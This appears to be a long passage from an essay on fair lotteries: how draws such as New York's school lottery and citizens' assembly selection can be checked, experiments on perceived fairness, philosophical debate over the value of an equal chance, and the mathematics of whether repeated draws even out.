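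Repeating a draw until it gives the wanted result is harder to detect, because each draw is fair. If a manager draws one name from a hundred 69 times, his niece has an even chance of winning at least once, and he can film every draw and keep only the recording in which she wins. Announcing the time and source of the draw in advance prevents this, because only one result can count. The organiser should also say beforehand what would justify a second draw. Addis Ababa had good grounds for its second draw, but a city that cancelled a result because it disliked the winners could give a similar explanation.

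### New York's school lottery numbers

New York City's school lottery shows how much claimants can check when the organiser has made little effort to help them. The city's Department of Education assigns about 150,000 children a year to middle and high schools. Families list up to 12 schools in order of preference, and each school sorts its applicants by priority. A computer tries each child at their first choice, and each school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicants. The rest move to their next choice, where they may displace others, and this repeats until nobody moves. Random numbers break ties between children with the same priority.

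In 2021, after the pandemic had disrupted tests and grades, New York City stopped academic screening at every middle school and some selective high schools. Amélie Marian, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, wrote in a letter printed in *More on NYC school choice lotteries* (2022) that the random number, designed as a tie-breaker, was "now the main deciding factor".

Parents asked to see the numbers. *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (Marian, 2023) reports that the department replied that they were "truly random" but that families could not understand them. Parents then organised requests under the state's freedom of information law, and the department began sending out numbers after the 2021 results. In 2022 it showed all applicants their numbers a week before the deadline, and in 2023 it showed them from the start of the application season.

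#### Reading a number

One child's lottery number is 6ba829b3-fa99-4752-a931-2119fb0c1fea. Each character has sixteen possible values, 0 to 9 and then a to f. Marian recognised this as a standard format for random identifiers and worked out from families' results that the city sorted the numbers from left to right, lowest first. In practice, only the first few characters matter. This number begins with 6b, which is 107 in decimal (6 × 16 + 11). Since 107 of the 256 possible two-character beginnings are lower, and therefore better, the child is about 42% of the way down the list.

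Small groups can stray from these averages, and Marian used simulations to find out how far. Among 600 applicants to a school, a number that begins with 3a should stand about 23% of the way down the list. It stood between 21% and 25% in four simulations out of five, and between 18% and 28% in the extreme cases. Smaller groups varied more. A few friends can easily all have bad numbers, and Marian says parents often take this as a sign of rigging.

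To find out how good a number each school required, she asked families for the first two characters of their child's lottery number, the school the child got and the schools they had ranked higher. Each school's cutoff lay between the worst number that won a place and the best number that was turned down. Beacon High School, one of the most popular, required a perfect assessment score and a number that began with 6 or lower. One child with a perfect score and a number beginning with 6f got no offer. Another school gave full marks to everyone who handed in an essay, so the lottery decided among them.

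The survey received 647 responses from high school applicants in 2023 but covered only about a quarter of the high schools. About 72% of applicants were from low-income families, compared with 9% of respondents. In *2025 NYC HS Admission Lottery Results*, Marian was still asking families for their lottery numbers because the department had not published its cutoffs.

#### What families caught and what they could not

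The department had promised to draw a new number for every waiting list. After comparing notes, parents suspected that it hadn't, and in July 2022 the department confirmed that it had reused the old numbers at some schools. Children with bad numbers were unlucky twice, while some who already had good places got several more offers. Earlier that year, parents had discovered that cancelling an application and starting again produced a new number, so a family could keep drawing until it got a good one. The department denied that this was a glitch but said it would be fixed.

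Families still can't check how the department produces the numbers. An official with access to the system could generate numbers until one began with 0, which would take sixteen tries on average, and give it to a friend's child without the number looking odd. Outsiders can't rerun the match either. When Marian's allies requested the cutoffs for every school, the department said it had no such compilation.

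Showing families their numbers before they apply prevents one kind of cheating, because nobody can then change a number without the family noticing. The city could prevent more cheating by using a published formula to compute each number from the child's existing identification number and a future state lottery result. Every family could then recompute its own number.

Marian thinks that the lack of transparency is the main cause of mistrust, which is plausible, but she did not measure trust before and after the department released the numbers. Parents could still find their child's number difficult to decode, according to Chalkbeat's 2024 guide *Middle and high school admissions season is here*. Many parents also resent having one number for all schools, since a bad draw hurts a child's chances at every school. Research that Marian cites suggests that a single number slightly raises children's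 chances of getting their first choice and leaves the risk of no offer about the same.

### Citizens' assemblies and a published list of panels

A draw is harder to check when the organiser needs a balanced group instead of one winner. A citizens' assembly, for example, is a panel of randomly chosen people who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers invite thousands of people, then pick a panel from those who volunteer, with quotas for features such as age and gender. These quotas often make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance. If a panel of 20 must be half women, and 150 men and 50 women volunteer, each woman has a 20% chance on average and each man about 7%.

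Organisers have chosen dozens of panels with a program called Panelot. It assigns a probability to each possible panel, so that the volunteer with the smallest chance of serving has as large a chance as the quotas allow, then does the same for the next smallest, and so on. It then picks a panel inside the computer. As Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021), in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, point out, an onlooker can't confirm that any given volunteer had a chance at all. They propose to replace the hidden pick with a public one:

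1. The computer finds the fairest probabilities, as before.
2. It turns them into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, all of which meet the quotas. A panel with a high probability appears several times.
3. The organisers publish the list, with codes in place of names.
4. Lottery machines draw three digits in public, and the panel with that number serves.

In 2020, organisers chose an assembly in Michigan by drawing one of 1,000 possible panels at random. In a lottery like this, volunteers can work out their chances by counting the panels they appear on. Someone who appears on 83 of the 1,000 has an 8.3% chance.

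The method loses some fairness because the list can express chances only in thousandths. If the fairest rule gave each of three panels a one-third chance, the list would have to contain one of them 334 times and the others 333 times each. Real cases involve many more panels, and the rounding errors can add up for a volunteer who sits on several of them. Flanigan and colleagues prove limits on how much anyone's chance can change. These limits tighten as the list grows, and drawing from a list ten times as long takes only one more ball.

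In tests on 11 real pools of volunteers from seven organisations, the method made the draw more open with very little loss to the volunteers least likely to be chosen. The best lists found lowered the smallest chance in a pool by no more than 0.0021, so a volunteer with a 5% chance would still have had at least 4.79%. Two simpler ways of rounding lowered it by at most 0.0066 and 0.0091 in the reported runs.

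Onlookers still can't tell whether the published chances are the fairest ones available. Quotas sometimes force the computer to include certain people on almost every panel, for instance when few volunteers belong to a group that must have a seat. Flanigan and colleagues concede that onlookers can't distinguish a list shaped by such quotas from one that somebody has engineered to favour a friend. The list also doesn't let anyone check the earlier stages, such as who received an invitation.

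### Whether checking makes people more willing to accept a draw

In Schmidt and Trautmann's experiment, losers were much less suspicious after a public draw than after a private one. But people also judge draws by features unrelated to honesty or odds. In *On the fairness of random procedures*, Eliaz and Rubinstein (2014) asked 677 students from 58 countries to compare six pairs of essentially equivalent procedures. All the students had taken or were taking a course in game theory.

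| Decision | Procedure that more students called fairer | Alternative | Called them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to fire an employee, by a vote of 15 people | The chair counts the votes in private, then shows them (56%) | The chair opens the votes one by one in front of the employee (18%) | 26% |
| The date of an exam | Every student writes down a choice, and a draw picks one note (52%) | A draw picks one student, who then chooses (5%) | 43% |
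| Which worker to fire among those who failed a test | The employer draws from all who failed (40%) | The employer reads the results in random order and fires the first who failed (6%) | 54% |
| Which twin gets their mother's kidney | The doctor tosses a coin (31%) | The mother tosses it (10%) | 58% |
| Which of two candidates gets a job | The one whose name comes out (14%) | The one whose name stays in (2%) | 84% |
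| Which of 20 people gets a prize | The first name drawn (23%) | The first name drawn twice (21%) | 56% |

Eliaz and Rubinstein classified the students by their answers to the first four questions. About 30% followed intuition, meaning they chose the more popular procedure at least three times. Another 31% called the two procedures equal at least three times. Each group covers nine of the 81 possible sets of answers, so 11% of students would fall into each if all sets were equally likely. The other 39% fitted neither description. The classification also predicted later answers. On the question about the job, 97% of those who usually saw no difference called the procedures equal, compared with 71% of the intuitive group.

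In the working-paper version, students who saw no difference took about as long to answer as the others, so they were probably not just careless. The order of the questions made only a small difference. But people who study game theory are probably more likely than most to notice that two procedures have the same odds, so the intuitive group may be larger among the general public.

Eliaz and Rubinstein suggest that a procedure seems fairer if everyone takes part, if people stay on an equal footing for as long as possible, if nobody feels responsible for the result, and if the device is familiar. They did not test each feature separately, so these are interpretations of the answers. The features can conflict. Households in Kiryandongo took part by drawing their own balls, but this made them feel responsible for what they drew.

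Openness can even make a procedure seem less fair. Most students preferred a private count of the votes on whether to fire an employee to a count in front of the employee. Eliaz and Rubinstein suggest that an open count makes the committee member whose vote happens to complete the majority look responsible for the firing.

#### Public and private draws in field trials

Losers' resentment can also distort the results when researchers test aid programmes. Aldashev, Kirchsteiger and Sebald (2017), in *Assignment Procedure Biases in Randomised Policy Experiments*, argue that losers take a draw better when it is public. They base this on a mathematical model, not an experiment. In the model, a participant who puts in effort *e* gains *e* with the programme's help or *e*/2 without it, less *e*² for the effort. A participant with no feelings about the organiser would choose an effort of 1/2 with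 help and 1/4 without.

Aldashev and colleagues assume that people work harder for an organiser who has treated them kindly and less hard for one who has not. If participants think the organiser picked the winners, winners work harder than they otherwise would and losers work less hard. A public lottery that people trust reduces both reactions, so the programme's measured effect is closer to its true one. This result assumes that people regard a private draw as a deliberate choice.

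The older trials they discuss do not compare public draws with private ones. In one trial in Tanzania, farmers who knew they had received ordinary seeds had much smaller harvests than farmers who did not know which seeds they had. Losing the draw may have discouraged them, but that does not show that watching it would have helped.

A post on a World Bank blog raised the opposite possibility, that a public ceremony could increase resentment by making the prize seem more important and the losers more visible. Its author proposed randomly assigning participants to a public or private draw, and asked whether anyone had tried this.

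*RCTs, Awareness, and Assignment Effects* (Hnilo, 2026) reports a trial in rural India where the prize was a soil test and a subsidy for fertiliser and other farm supplies. In 39 villages, farmers drew balls from a closed bag in front of one another, and a green ball won. In another 39, a staff member read out the winners and explained that a computer in the office had chosen them. Everyone in both sets of villages learned who had won, so the trial tests the effect of seeing the draw but not the effect of losing in public.

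The choice between a public draw and a computer draw made almost no difference to winners, but it affected losers. In the survey after the draw, losers in the public-draw villages were less inclined than losers in the computer villages to attribute their results to their own effort, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. By the next survey, they also reported higher well-being, by about a third of a standard deviation. This fits the idea that people accept bad luck more easily after seeing it happen.

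However, 26% of farmers in the public-draw villages had dropped out by the survey after the draw, compared with 20% in the computer villages. This gap had almost closed by the following survey. The most disappointed losers may have left, which would make those who remained look happier. A stricter statistical test that allows for the small number of village clusters also showed no reliable difference between the two groups of losers across the seven outcomes together. None of those outcomes measured whether farmers thought the draw was fair.

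The clearest evidence that a public draw reduces suspicion comes from small groups of students dividing €10. None of these studies compared public and private draws for something as valuable as a job or a kidney, or tested whether claimants trust a randomness beacon as much as balls drawn from a bucket. A draw that everyone can check will not satisfy people who think a lottery is the wrong way to choose, like many of Rio de Janeiro's housing applicants.

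## What an equal chance gives the person who loses

Suppose the employer's coin toss is fair and Omar loses. He can't complain about the toss, but he had as good a claim to the job as Ruth, and now she has it and he has nothing. He may wonder whether the employer treated him fairly or only gave him a fair chance, which was gone once the coin landed. Economists and philosophers disagree about this, largely because they disagree about whether a chance is worth having for its own sake.

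### Diamond's objection to adding up utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism in which the best option is the one with the highest total expected utility. Utility is a number for how good a result is for a person, and expected utility is its average over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Say that the job has a utility of 1 for whoever gets it, and that missing out has a utility of 0. If Ruth gets the job with probability *p*, her expected utility is *p* and Omar's is 1 − *p*. The total is

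*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1,

whatever *p* is. So giving the job to Ruth outright (*p* = 1) scores exactly the same as tossing a coin (*p* = ½).

The economist Peter Diamond objected with an example of this kind in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Many people would say the toss is better because it gives both claimants a chance, and a theory that ranks the options as equal leaves something out.

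One way to agree with Diamond is to score the claimants' expected utilities with a formula that rewards equality, such as adding their square roots. Giving Ruth the job outright then scores √1 + √0 = 1, while the toss scores √½ + √½, or about 1.41. But the order of the steps matters. If we apply the same formula to each possible result and average afterwards, the toss scores

½ × (√1 + √0) + ½ × (√0 + √1) = 1,

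the same as giving the job away outright. Somebody who cares only about equal results therefore has no more reason to toss the coin than Harsanyi had, since one person ends up with everything either way. The case for the toss has to rest on the chances themselves.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the ordinary rules of rational choice also apply to people who judge for a whole society. Diamond's preference breaks State Dominance, which Bradley and Stefánsson define in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* roughly as the rule that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good results however events turn out. If the coin lands heads, Ruth gets the job, and if it lands tails, Omar does. Those results are equally good, so by this rule the toss can't be better than giving the job directly to either of them. A defender of Harsanyi can accept that a coin toss prevents favouritism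 or spares people some resentment, because those benefits would raise somebody's utility. Apart from them, the toss doesn't seem to improve anything.

Bradley and Stefánsson answer that this argument is based only on who ends up with the good. If we also record each person's chance, the toss gives each person half a chance, while the other options give one person certainty and the other no chance. They suggest that chances have diminishing value, so that going from no chance to an even chance is worth more than going from an even chance to certainty. For example, if a half chance of the job were worth 0.6 as much as the job, the toss would provide a total value of 1.2, and giving the job directly would provide only 1. They also think that Omar is better off for having had a chance even though he lost, which Harsanyi's side would deny.

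### The mother who tosses only once

The economist Mark Machina told a story in 1989 that shows why it matters whether a past chance still counts. In the version that Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) give in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child, so she tosses one, and Abby wins. Ben then points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abby the treat, so she ought to toss again. She replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance."

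Ben's argument is stronger than it looks. If his mother used the square-root formula to score her options afresh after the toss, giving the treat to Abby would score 1 and tossing again would score 1.41. She would keep tossing, and nobody would ever eat the treat. To stop, she has to take into account a risk that the children have already run. Decision theorists call someone who does this "resolute", meaning that she keeps judging her choices from the position in which she made her plan.

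Bradley and Stefánsson give the mother a reason to refuse Ben a second toss. If she tosses again only when Ben loses, he has a half chance of winning the first toss and a quarter chance of losing it and winning the second. That gives him three quarters altogether and Abby one quarter, so their chances are no longer equal. Promising a second toss whoever won the first would keep the chances equal, but then only the second toss would decide anything, and the loser could ask for a third. Bradley and Stefánsson also mention another explanation, that Abby owns the treat once the coin has landed, so Ben no longer has a claim to it.

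Bradley and Stefánsson think the reason to stand by a draw holds even when changing the result would do slightly more good. Suppose the employer could have given the job to a third candidate, for whom it would be worth 100, but instead tossed a coin between Ruth and Omar, for whom the delay makes it worth only 99. Once Ruth has won, the employer could add a point of value by switching to the third candidate. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this would destroy the benefit the toss gave both Ruth and Omar. That seems right if the employer would always switch, because then neither of them ever had a real chance. It is less clear what a single unplanned switch would take from Omar, who has already lost.

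### Four accounts of a fair lottery

John Broome, whose weighted lotteries have already come up, thinks that a lottery gives claimants part of what fairness owes them. His argument runs as follows:

1. Fairness requires the decision maker to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal satisfaction.
2. With one indivisible good, that would mean giving it to nobody, and avoiding this waste usually matters more than the unfairness of giving it to one person.
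3. A chance of getting the good is a "surrogate satisfaction" of a claim.
4. An equal chance therefore goes some way towards equal treatment, and a lottery is fairer than simply choosing somebody.

Step 2 has the odd consequence that an employer who left the post empty would treat Ruth and Omar with perfect fairness. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as writing that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get nothing. Saunders (2010), in *Fairness between competing claims*, criticises Broome for limiting fairness to how claimants do relative to each other and for holding that fairness doesn't itself require anybody to satisfy a claim. If Saunders is right, Omar's unmet claim makes the outcome less than fully fair, and not just unlucky for him, even after an honest toss.

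The philosopher David Wasserman attacks step 3. A chance, on his objection, matters to a person only because of the good it may bring. Omar's chance brought him nothing, so after the toss he holds nothing that could stand in for the job. Wasserman's phrase is that nobody can "eat chances". Broome can point out that a chance does have value beforehand, since Omar could reasonably have refused to sell his for a small sum. But that is the value of a prospect, and a lottery ticket is worthless the day after the draw. Wasserman's objection seems to me<br>

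## When repeated draws even out

Wasserman's point that nobody can eat chances is weaker in the canteen, where Omar can expect to eat about fifty of the hundred lunches. According to Singh and colleagues, two equal claimants who face a new toss each time will win "approximately the same number of times". But only their shares of the wins, not the number of wins, come out nearly equal, and then only under certain conditions.

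### Shares converge while the gap grows

Suppose a fair coin decides *n* lunches. Score each toss as 1 if Omar wins and 0 if he loses. Either way the score is half a point from its average of ½, so its variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is ¼. The variances of independent tosses add up, so Omar's total number of wins has a variance of *n*/4 and a standard deviation of √*n*/2. His realised share is that total divided by *n*, so its standard deviation is

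1 / (2√*n*).

Four times as many tosses therefore halve the typical error in his share.

The gap between Omar's wins and Ruth's behaves differently. Each toss moves it by one, up or down, so the gap has a variance of *n* and a standard deviation of √*n*. Over a long series it follows a bell curve centred on zero. The average size of such a quantity, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about

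√(2*n*/π).

MathWorld's *Random Walk* also gives exact values, and the approximation is close even for short series. After four tosses the expected gap is exactly 1.5 wins, and the approximation gives 1.6.

| Tosses | Standard deviation of a share | Expected gap in wins | Gap as a fraction of all wins | Chance that a share lies between 45% and 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 1 | 100% | 0% |
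| 10 | 16 points | 2.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 5 points | 8 | 8% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 25 | 2.5% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 80 | 0.8% | almost 100% |

A quantity that follows a bell curve stays within 1.96 standard deviations of its average 95% of the time. For Omar to have a 95% chance of a share between 45% and 55%, 1.96/(2√*n*) must be at most 0.05, which takes about 385 tosses, or a little over a year at one lunch a day.

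An exact tie becomes less likely as the series gets longer. Meyer and Lehman (2003), in *Sampling; Random Walk*, put the chance of exactly 50 heads in 100 flips at about 8%, and of exactly 500 in 1,000 at under 3%. Ruth and Omar also trade the lead less often than one might expect. According to MathWorld, the most likely number of lead changes is zero. In a hundred tosses, there is about a 16% chance that the lead never changes, and about half the time the two are never tied after the fiftieth toss.

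Whether Omar does better over the long series than the short one depends on what he counts. After 10,000 tosses he may be 80 lunches behind, ten times as many as after 100, but he has missed a much smaller fraction of the food. Benade, Kazachkov and colleagues, in *How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* (2018), count that smaller fraction as success. They study settings such as food banks, which must hand out donations as they arrive, and measure envy by how much more a claimant values another's goods than their own. They call envy "vanishing" if the amount per round falls towards zero, even if the total keeps growing. Giving each item to a randomly chosen claimant achieves this.

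They also prove that no rule can do much better if an opponent chooses each item's value to create as much envy as possible. *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items* (2026) notes that this is true even with two claimants. But taking turns does far better for lunches that Ruth and Omar want equally.

Vanishing envy seems a reasonable standard for lunches, since missing one doesn't leave anyone hungry years later. It is less convincing for things people can keep. If the prize is a $1,000 bonus, the expected gap is about $8,000 after a hundred draws and about $80,000 after ten thousand, and Omar may well care more about the dollars than the percentages. In *Game Mechanisms & Procedural Fairness*, Looks and Loui (2003) similarly observe that repetition in games can get rid of freakish results but may also widen the spread.

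Both gaps shrink if the total stays fixed and is split into smaller draws. Suppose a firm has $10,000 to hand out by coin toss. With one toss for the full amount, the gap is $10,000. With a hundred tosses for $100 each, the expected gap is about $800, and with ten thousand tosses for $1 each, it is about $80. Adding more draws of the same size evens out only the shares.

With more than two claimants, shares take more draws to even out. If the canteen raffles 1,000 lunches among a hundred people, with a fresh draw each time, each person can expect ten. But on average one of the hundred will get three or fewer, and one or two will get at least 18. The standard deviation of a person's share falls to a tenth of the expected share after 100 lunches for two people, but only after 9,900 for a hundred.

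Chen and Long prove a related result for goods of differing value. They score an allocation by its worst-off claimant, comparing that person's goods, plus the best good that somebody else got, with an equal share. In the hardest cases, the average score from fresh equal-chance draws falls towards zero as *n*, now the number of claimants, grows, but only slowly, in proportion to 1/log *n*.

### Conditions that the canteen happens to meet

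The canteen draws even out because the same two people come back every day for a long time, and because the lunches are small, similar and decided by separate tosses. Many real lotteries lack at least one of these features.

Repeated draws don't even out for claimants who take part only once. A cashier at a motorway service station might toss a coin between pairs of customers for a free coffee hundreds of times a week, but a customer who doesn't return gets one coffee or none.

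Some series of draws involve the same people but are too short to even out reliably. The two nurses who toss a coin for Christmas Day off every year for ten years can each expect to get it five times, but there is an 11% chance that one of them will get it at least eight times. Ten years is also a long time to wait for the draws to even out, since a nurse with small children at the start may have teenagers by the end.

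For repeated draws to even out, a later win must also make up for an earlier loss. Two lunches next week roughly make up for two missed this week, but a second kidney is of little use to somebody who already has a working transplant, and a school place at fifteen doesn't replace one at eleven. Even when prizes are identical, their timing may matter more to one claimant than another. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) therefore uses two measures of ex post fairness in repeated competition for a resource: the standard deviation, across claimants, of how often each got access, and the standard deviation of what that access was worth to them. Ruth and Omar might each win a parking space on fifty days, but if Omar won his mostly on days when he could have walked, the result is even in access but uneven in value. To calculate the value, a decision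 maker must know how urgently each person needed the space each day, which people may not report truthfully.

#### Draws that depend on one another

New York's single lottery number made one draw decide a child's priority at every school on the family's list. Weaker links between draws also make the results much less even. Suppose the canteen's coin is bent and lands on one side 66% of the time, and Ruth and Omar drew for sides on the first morning without knowing this. Before that draw, each had an even chance of winning every lunch, but after a hundred lunches one of them will have won about 66.

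If the correlation between any two draws is *ρ* (the Greek letter rho, which is 0 for independent draws and 1 for draws that always agree), then *n* draws even out the shares only as well as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For the bent coin *ρ* is about 0.1, so a hundred tosses count as about nine. However long the series goes on, it never counts as more than about ten.

Draws even out even less when winning one prize helps a person win later ones. A simple model of this is the Pólya urn. A bowl starts with one slip for Ruth and one for Omar, and after each draw the winning slip goes back in with another bearing the same name. Jobs work a little like this, since the experience gained in one helps to win the next. Before the first draw, Ruth and Omar have equal chances of winning each prize. But after a hundred draws, Omar is equally likely to have won any number of prizes from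 0 to 100. The chance that his share lies between 40% and 60% is only about 21%, compared with 96% if a fair coin decided each prize. By the formula above, even an endless series of such draws evens out only as much as three independent coin tosses.

#### Losing before the series is over

Claimants also have to survive long enough for repeated draws to even out. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two villages gets a daily delivery of food, and neither village can last seven days without one. Over a hundred days, there is about a 32% chance that a particular village will lose seven tosses in a row. That village is very likely to win nearly half the tosses overall, but this doesn't help anyone who has already starved. Similarly, kidney patients who lose a draw may be able to enter another, but some will die first. Records that include only the survivors would then make the draws look more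 even than they were.

### When the stakes differ

The sums so far treat every prize as equal. Let *w* be the stake in each round, so that winning a round adds *w* to the value a claimant holds. Each round then contributes *w*²/4 to the variance of Omar's total. His share is that total divided by the sum of all the stakes, so its standard deviation is √(sum of *w*²) / (2 × sum of *w*). Setting this equal to 1/(2√*n*) gives the number of equal draws that would even out the shares just as well, which we can call the effective number of draws:

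(sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²).

Survey statisticians use the same formula to work out how much a sample shrinks, in effect, when some answers count more than others.

If every stake is the same, the effective number is the number of rounds. Suppose Ruth and Omar toss for 99 lunches and once for a weekend away that is worth a hundred lunches. The stakes add up to 199 and their squares to 10,099, so the effective number is 199² / 10,099, or about 3.9. By that measure, these hundred tosses even things out about as well as four equal ones. In practice the result is less balanced, because four equal tosses would end in a tie three times in eight, while here whoever wins the weekend finishes ahead even if the other person wins every lunch. Omar will almost certainly end up with about a quarter of the total value or about three-quarters.

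If the big prize is a job worth 10,000 lunches, the effective number of draws is 1.02. Ruth and Omar would need about 90,000 lunches, or almost 250 years at one a day, to make the whole series as even as a hundred equal draws. So it makes little sense to defend a job lottery by pointing out that the firm also shares out lunches and parking fairly.

Rare, very large prizes cause the same trouble when nobody tosses anything, as with the unexplored fishing ground in Igarashi and Oh's example. Igarashi and Oh also consider grounds where the daily catch of each fish follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of separate events, with the same average for tuna and salmon. There, a division that gives each fisher the same expected catch also gives the best available chance that neither will envy the other afterwards.

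### Who repeats

People who say that a lottery "repeats" may mean that the decision maker runs many draws or that each claimant enters many. These two kinds of repetition solve different problems.

| | Each claimant enters one draw | Each claimant enters many draws |
|---|---|---|
| Decision maker runs one draw | A family firm tosses a coin to choose its only employee. Nobody can check a record, and one applicant gets nothing. | A person applies to a hundred small firms that each hire once by lot. Luck may even out for the applicant, but no firm has a record to check. |
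| Decision maker runs many draws | A hospital allocates hundreds of kidneys by lot. Auditors can check its record, and groups come out about even, but each patient gets a kidney or doesn't. | A canteen tosses every day for lunch between the same two people. Auditors can check the record, and the shares converge. |

Suppose the hospital draws lots a thousand times between a man and a woman with equal claims to a kidney. If the draws are fair, there is about a 95% chance that men will get between 47% and 53% of the kidneys. The hospital can truthfully report that its lottery treats men and women alike, and outsiders can check this with the statistical tests described earlier. But a man who lost his draw doesn't benefit from the kidneys that other men received. The hospital's long record gives him some assurance that it didn't cheat him, which matters, but he is still as ill as before.

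Repeated draws can help someone who applies to many small firms. Suppose twenty firms each draw separately among ten equally good applicants for one job. Someone who applies to all twenty has a 10% chance at each and about a 12% chance of getting no offer. If all the firms relied on one shared draw, the chance of no offer would be 90%. Repetition helps quickly here because the applicant needs only one offer. But it helps only those who can keep applying, and nobody is responsible for making sure that the chances add up. Each firm could cite the other nineteen as a reason not to worry about the applicants who lose its own draw.

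Of the cases in the table, Singh and colleagues' remark about equal numbers of wins applies only to the canteen. Their job portal recommends people for many different posts, so it may be closer to the canteen than a single employer is, provided the same candidates stay on the site and the recommendations are worth about the same.

### Samuelson's lunch bet

More has been written about people's attitudes to repeated gambles with their own money. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering some colleagues a bet at lunch in which they would win $200 if they called a coin toss correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept "if you promise to let me make 100 such bets".

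Over a hundred bets he would win $5,000 on average, and he would lose money only if he called 33 or fewer correctly, which has about one chance in 2,300. Samuelson nevertheless thought his colleague had made a mistake. He proved that accepting the series is a mistake for anyone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could lead to. Such a person would turn down the hundredth bet if it were offered separately, whatever had happened in the other 99, so a series of 100 is worse for him than a series of 99. By the same reasoning, 99 bets are worse than 98, and so on down to no bets at all.

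Samuelson explains the mistake by pointing out that a long series of bets adds risks together. His colleague could lose $10,000, just as an insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures doubles its largest possible loss. Insurance becomes safer by dividing the same risk among more owners. The colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which have the same tiny chance of an overall loss but can never cost more than $100. Adding more $1,000 bonuses differs from dividing up a fixed $10,000 in the same way. Samuelson adds that almost anyone who maximizes expected utility will accept a favourable bet if it is small enough, because a small gain or loss hardly changes how much an extra dollar matters. On this account, willingness to bet depends largely on the size of the stake and not on repetition itself.

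Samuelson's theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. Samuelson warned that someone who would accept the bet when richer might reasonably agree to a long series. In *Adding Risks*, Ross (1999) reports that some behavioural economists thought it misguided to turn down a long series of good bets in order to follow expected utility theory. Ross argues that accepting such a series need not conflict with the theory.

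Alternatively, the colleague may have judged gains and losses from where he stood at the start. Suppose a dollar lost hurts him four times as much as a dollar won pleases him, and that he judges a series only by its final total. One bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 400 = −100 to him, so he refuses it. Two bets are worth −50, so he refuses those too. Three bets are worth +37.5, so he accepts. This matches Samuelson's report that the colleague also said he would not take two. He isn't maximizing expected utility in Samuelson's sense, because losing $100 hurts him less when he is already $400 up in the series, but his choices are not obviously foolish.

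Redelmeier and Tversky's *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* (1992) found that people sometimes reject a gamble offered once but accept it when it is to be repeated. Researchers disagree about why. One common theory is that people who look at gambles one at a time pay too much attention to the losses. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger's *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking* (2024) notes that many studies support this theory, but that recent work suggests it applies only in highly artificial settings.

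It is doubtful that people accept repeated draws because they foresee the results evening out. In the early 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people how likely it was that a fifty-fifty event would go one way between 45% and 55% of the time. The typical answer was about one in five, whether there were 10 events, 100 or 1,000. The true figures, shown in the table of tosses, are 25%, 73% and 99.9%. Someone who believes that a thousand tosses are no more likely to come out roughly even than ten has no reason to expect more equal results from the longer series. Such people may accept the canteen's coin toss simply because lunches are cheap.

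*On the Framing of Multiple Prospects* also reports that people readily lose sight of the series. When one gamble is singled out from a larger set, they tend to judge it by itself, and physicians choose differently case by case than when they consider the broader picture. A newspaper story about one patient who lost a draw for a kidney singles out a gamble in the same way, so readers will probably think about that patient, even though the hospital may think in terms of a thousand draws.

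People may also reasonably refuse to add up the results. In a mail survey, 400 voters, medical administrators and physicians considered a treatment that was risky but beneficial on average. Those who thought it made sense to add up gains and losses over different patients or occasions found the treatment much more attractive when it would be used repeatedly, while those who thought the results could not be added up saw essentially no difference between one use and many. Voters were more willing than physicians to add them up. The people surveyed seem to have applied the distinction between the canteen and the hospital without any mathematics. The survey concerned treatments, not lotteries between claimants, so it is only indirect evidence about how Ruth and Omar would react to a second toss.

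### Luck over a whole life

Omar may never compete with Ruth again, but he will have plenty of other luck, good and bad, with his health, teachers, landlords and the people he meets. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Elbow Room* (1984) that luck averages out in the long run. If so, losing one toss for a job might not matter much, because Omar could expect to make up for it elsewhere.

Neil Levy, another philosopher, replied that luck tends to compound. A child who is unlucky in her early schooling is more likely to be unlucky in her jobs and less able to cope with an illness. Her life is then more like the bowl with the extra slips than a series of fresh tosses. Lives also contain a few very large stakes, such as the country and family a person is born into, which reduce the effective number of draws however many small ones there are. People who die young also get fewer draws. Levy's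 argument seems stronger for large pieces of luck.

Dennett's idea works much better for small stakes. Suppose that all other luck gives people's lifetime fortunes a standard deviation of 100 units. A toss that leaves each person one unit better or worse off than expected, independently of everything else, raises this to √(100² + 1²), or 100.005. A toss with 50 units at stake raises it to about 112. For modest stakes, the added inequality grows with the square of the stake, so a toss for ten times as much adds about a hundred times the inequality. This may help explain why half of Keren and Teigen's students accepted a coin toss for the two friends' single night out. The friends didn't need another toss to even things out, because a disappointing evening, unlike losing a toss for a kidney, matters little next to all the other luck they will have.

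Even if good and bad luck even out over a life, it isn't clear that an employer may take that into account. For Broome, a claim is to a particular good. If Omar's claim to the job is as strong as Ruth's, a cheap flat or a happy marriage does nothing to satisfy it, and neither came from the employer. Someone who thinks fairness concerns how well whole lives go could answer that the source of the good luck doesn't matter. But that answer is awkward for anyone defending a coin toss, because if luck elsewhere in life counts, the employer ought to find out how much each applicant has had and give the job to the unluckier one.

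## Allocation rules that keep actual shares close to expected shares

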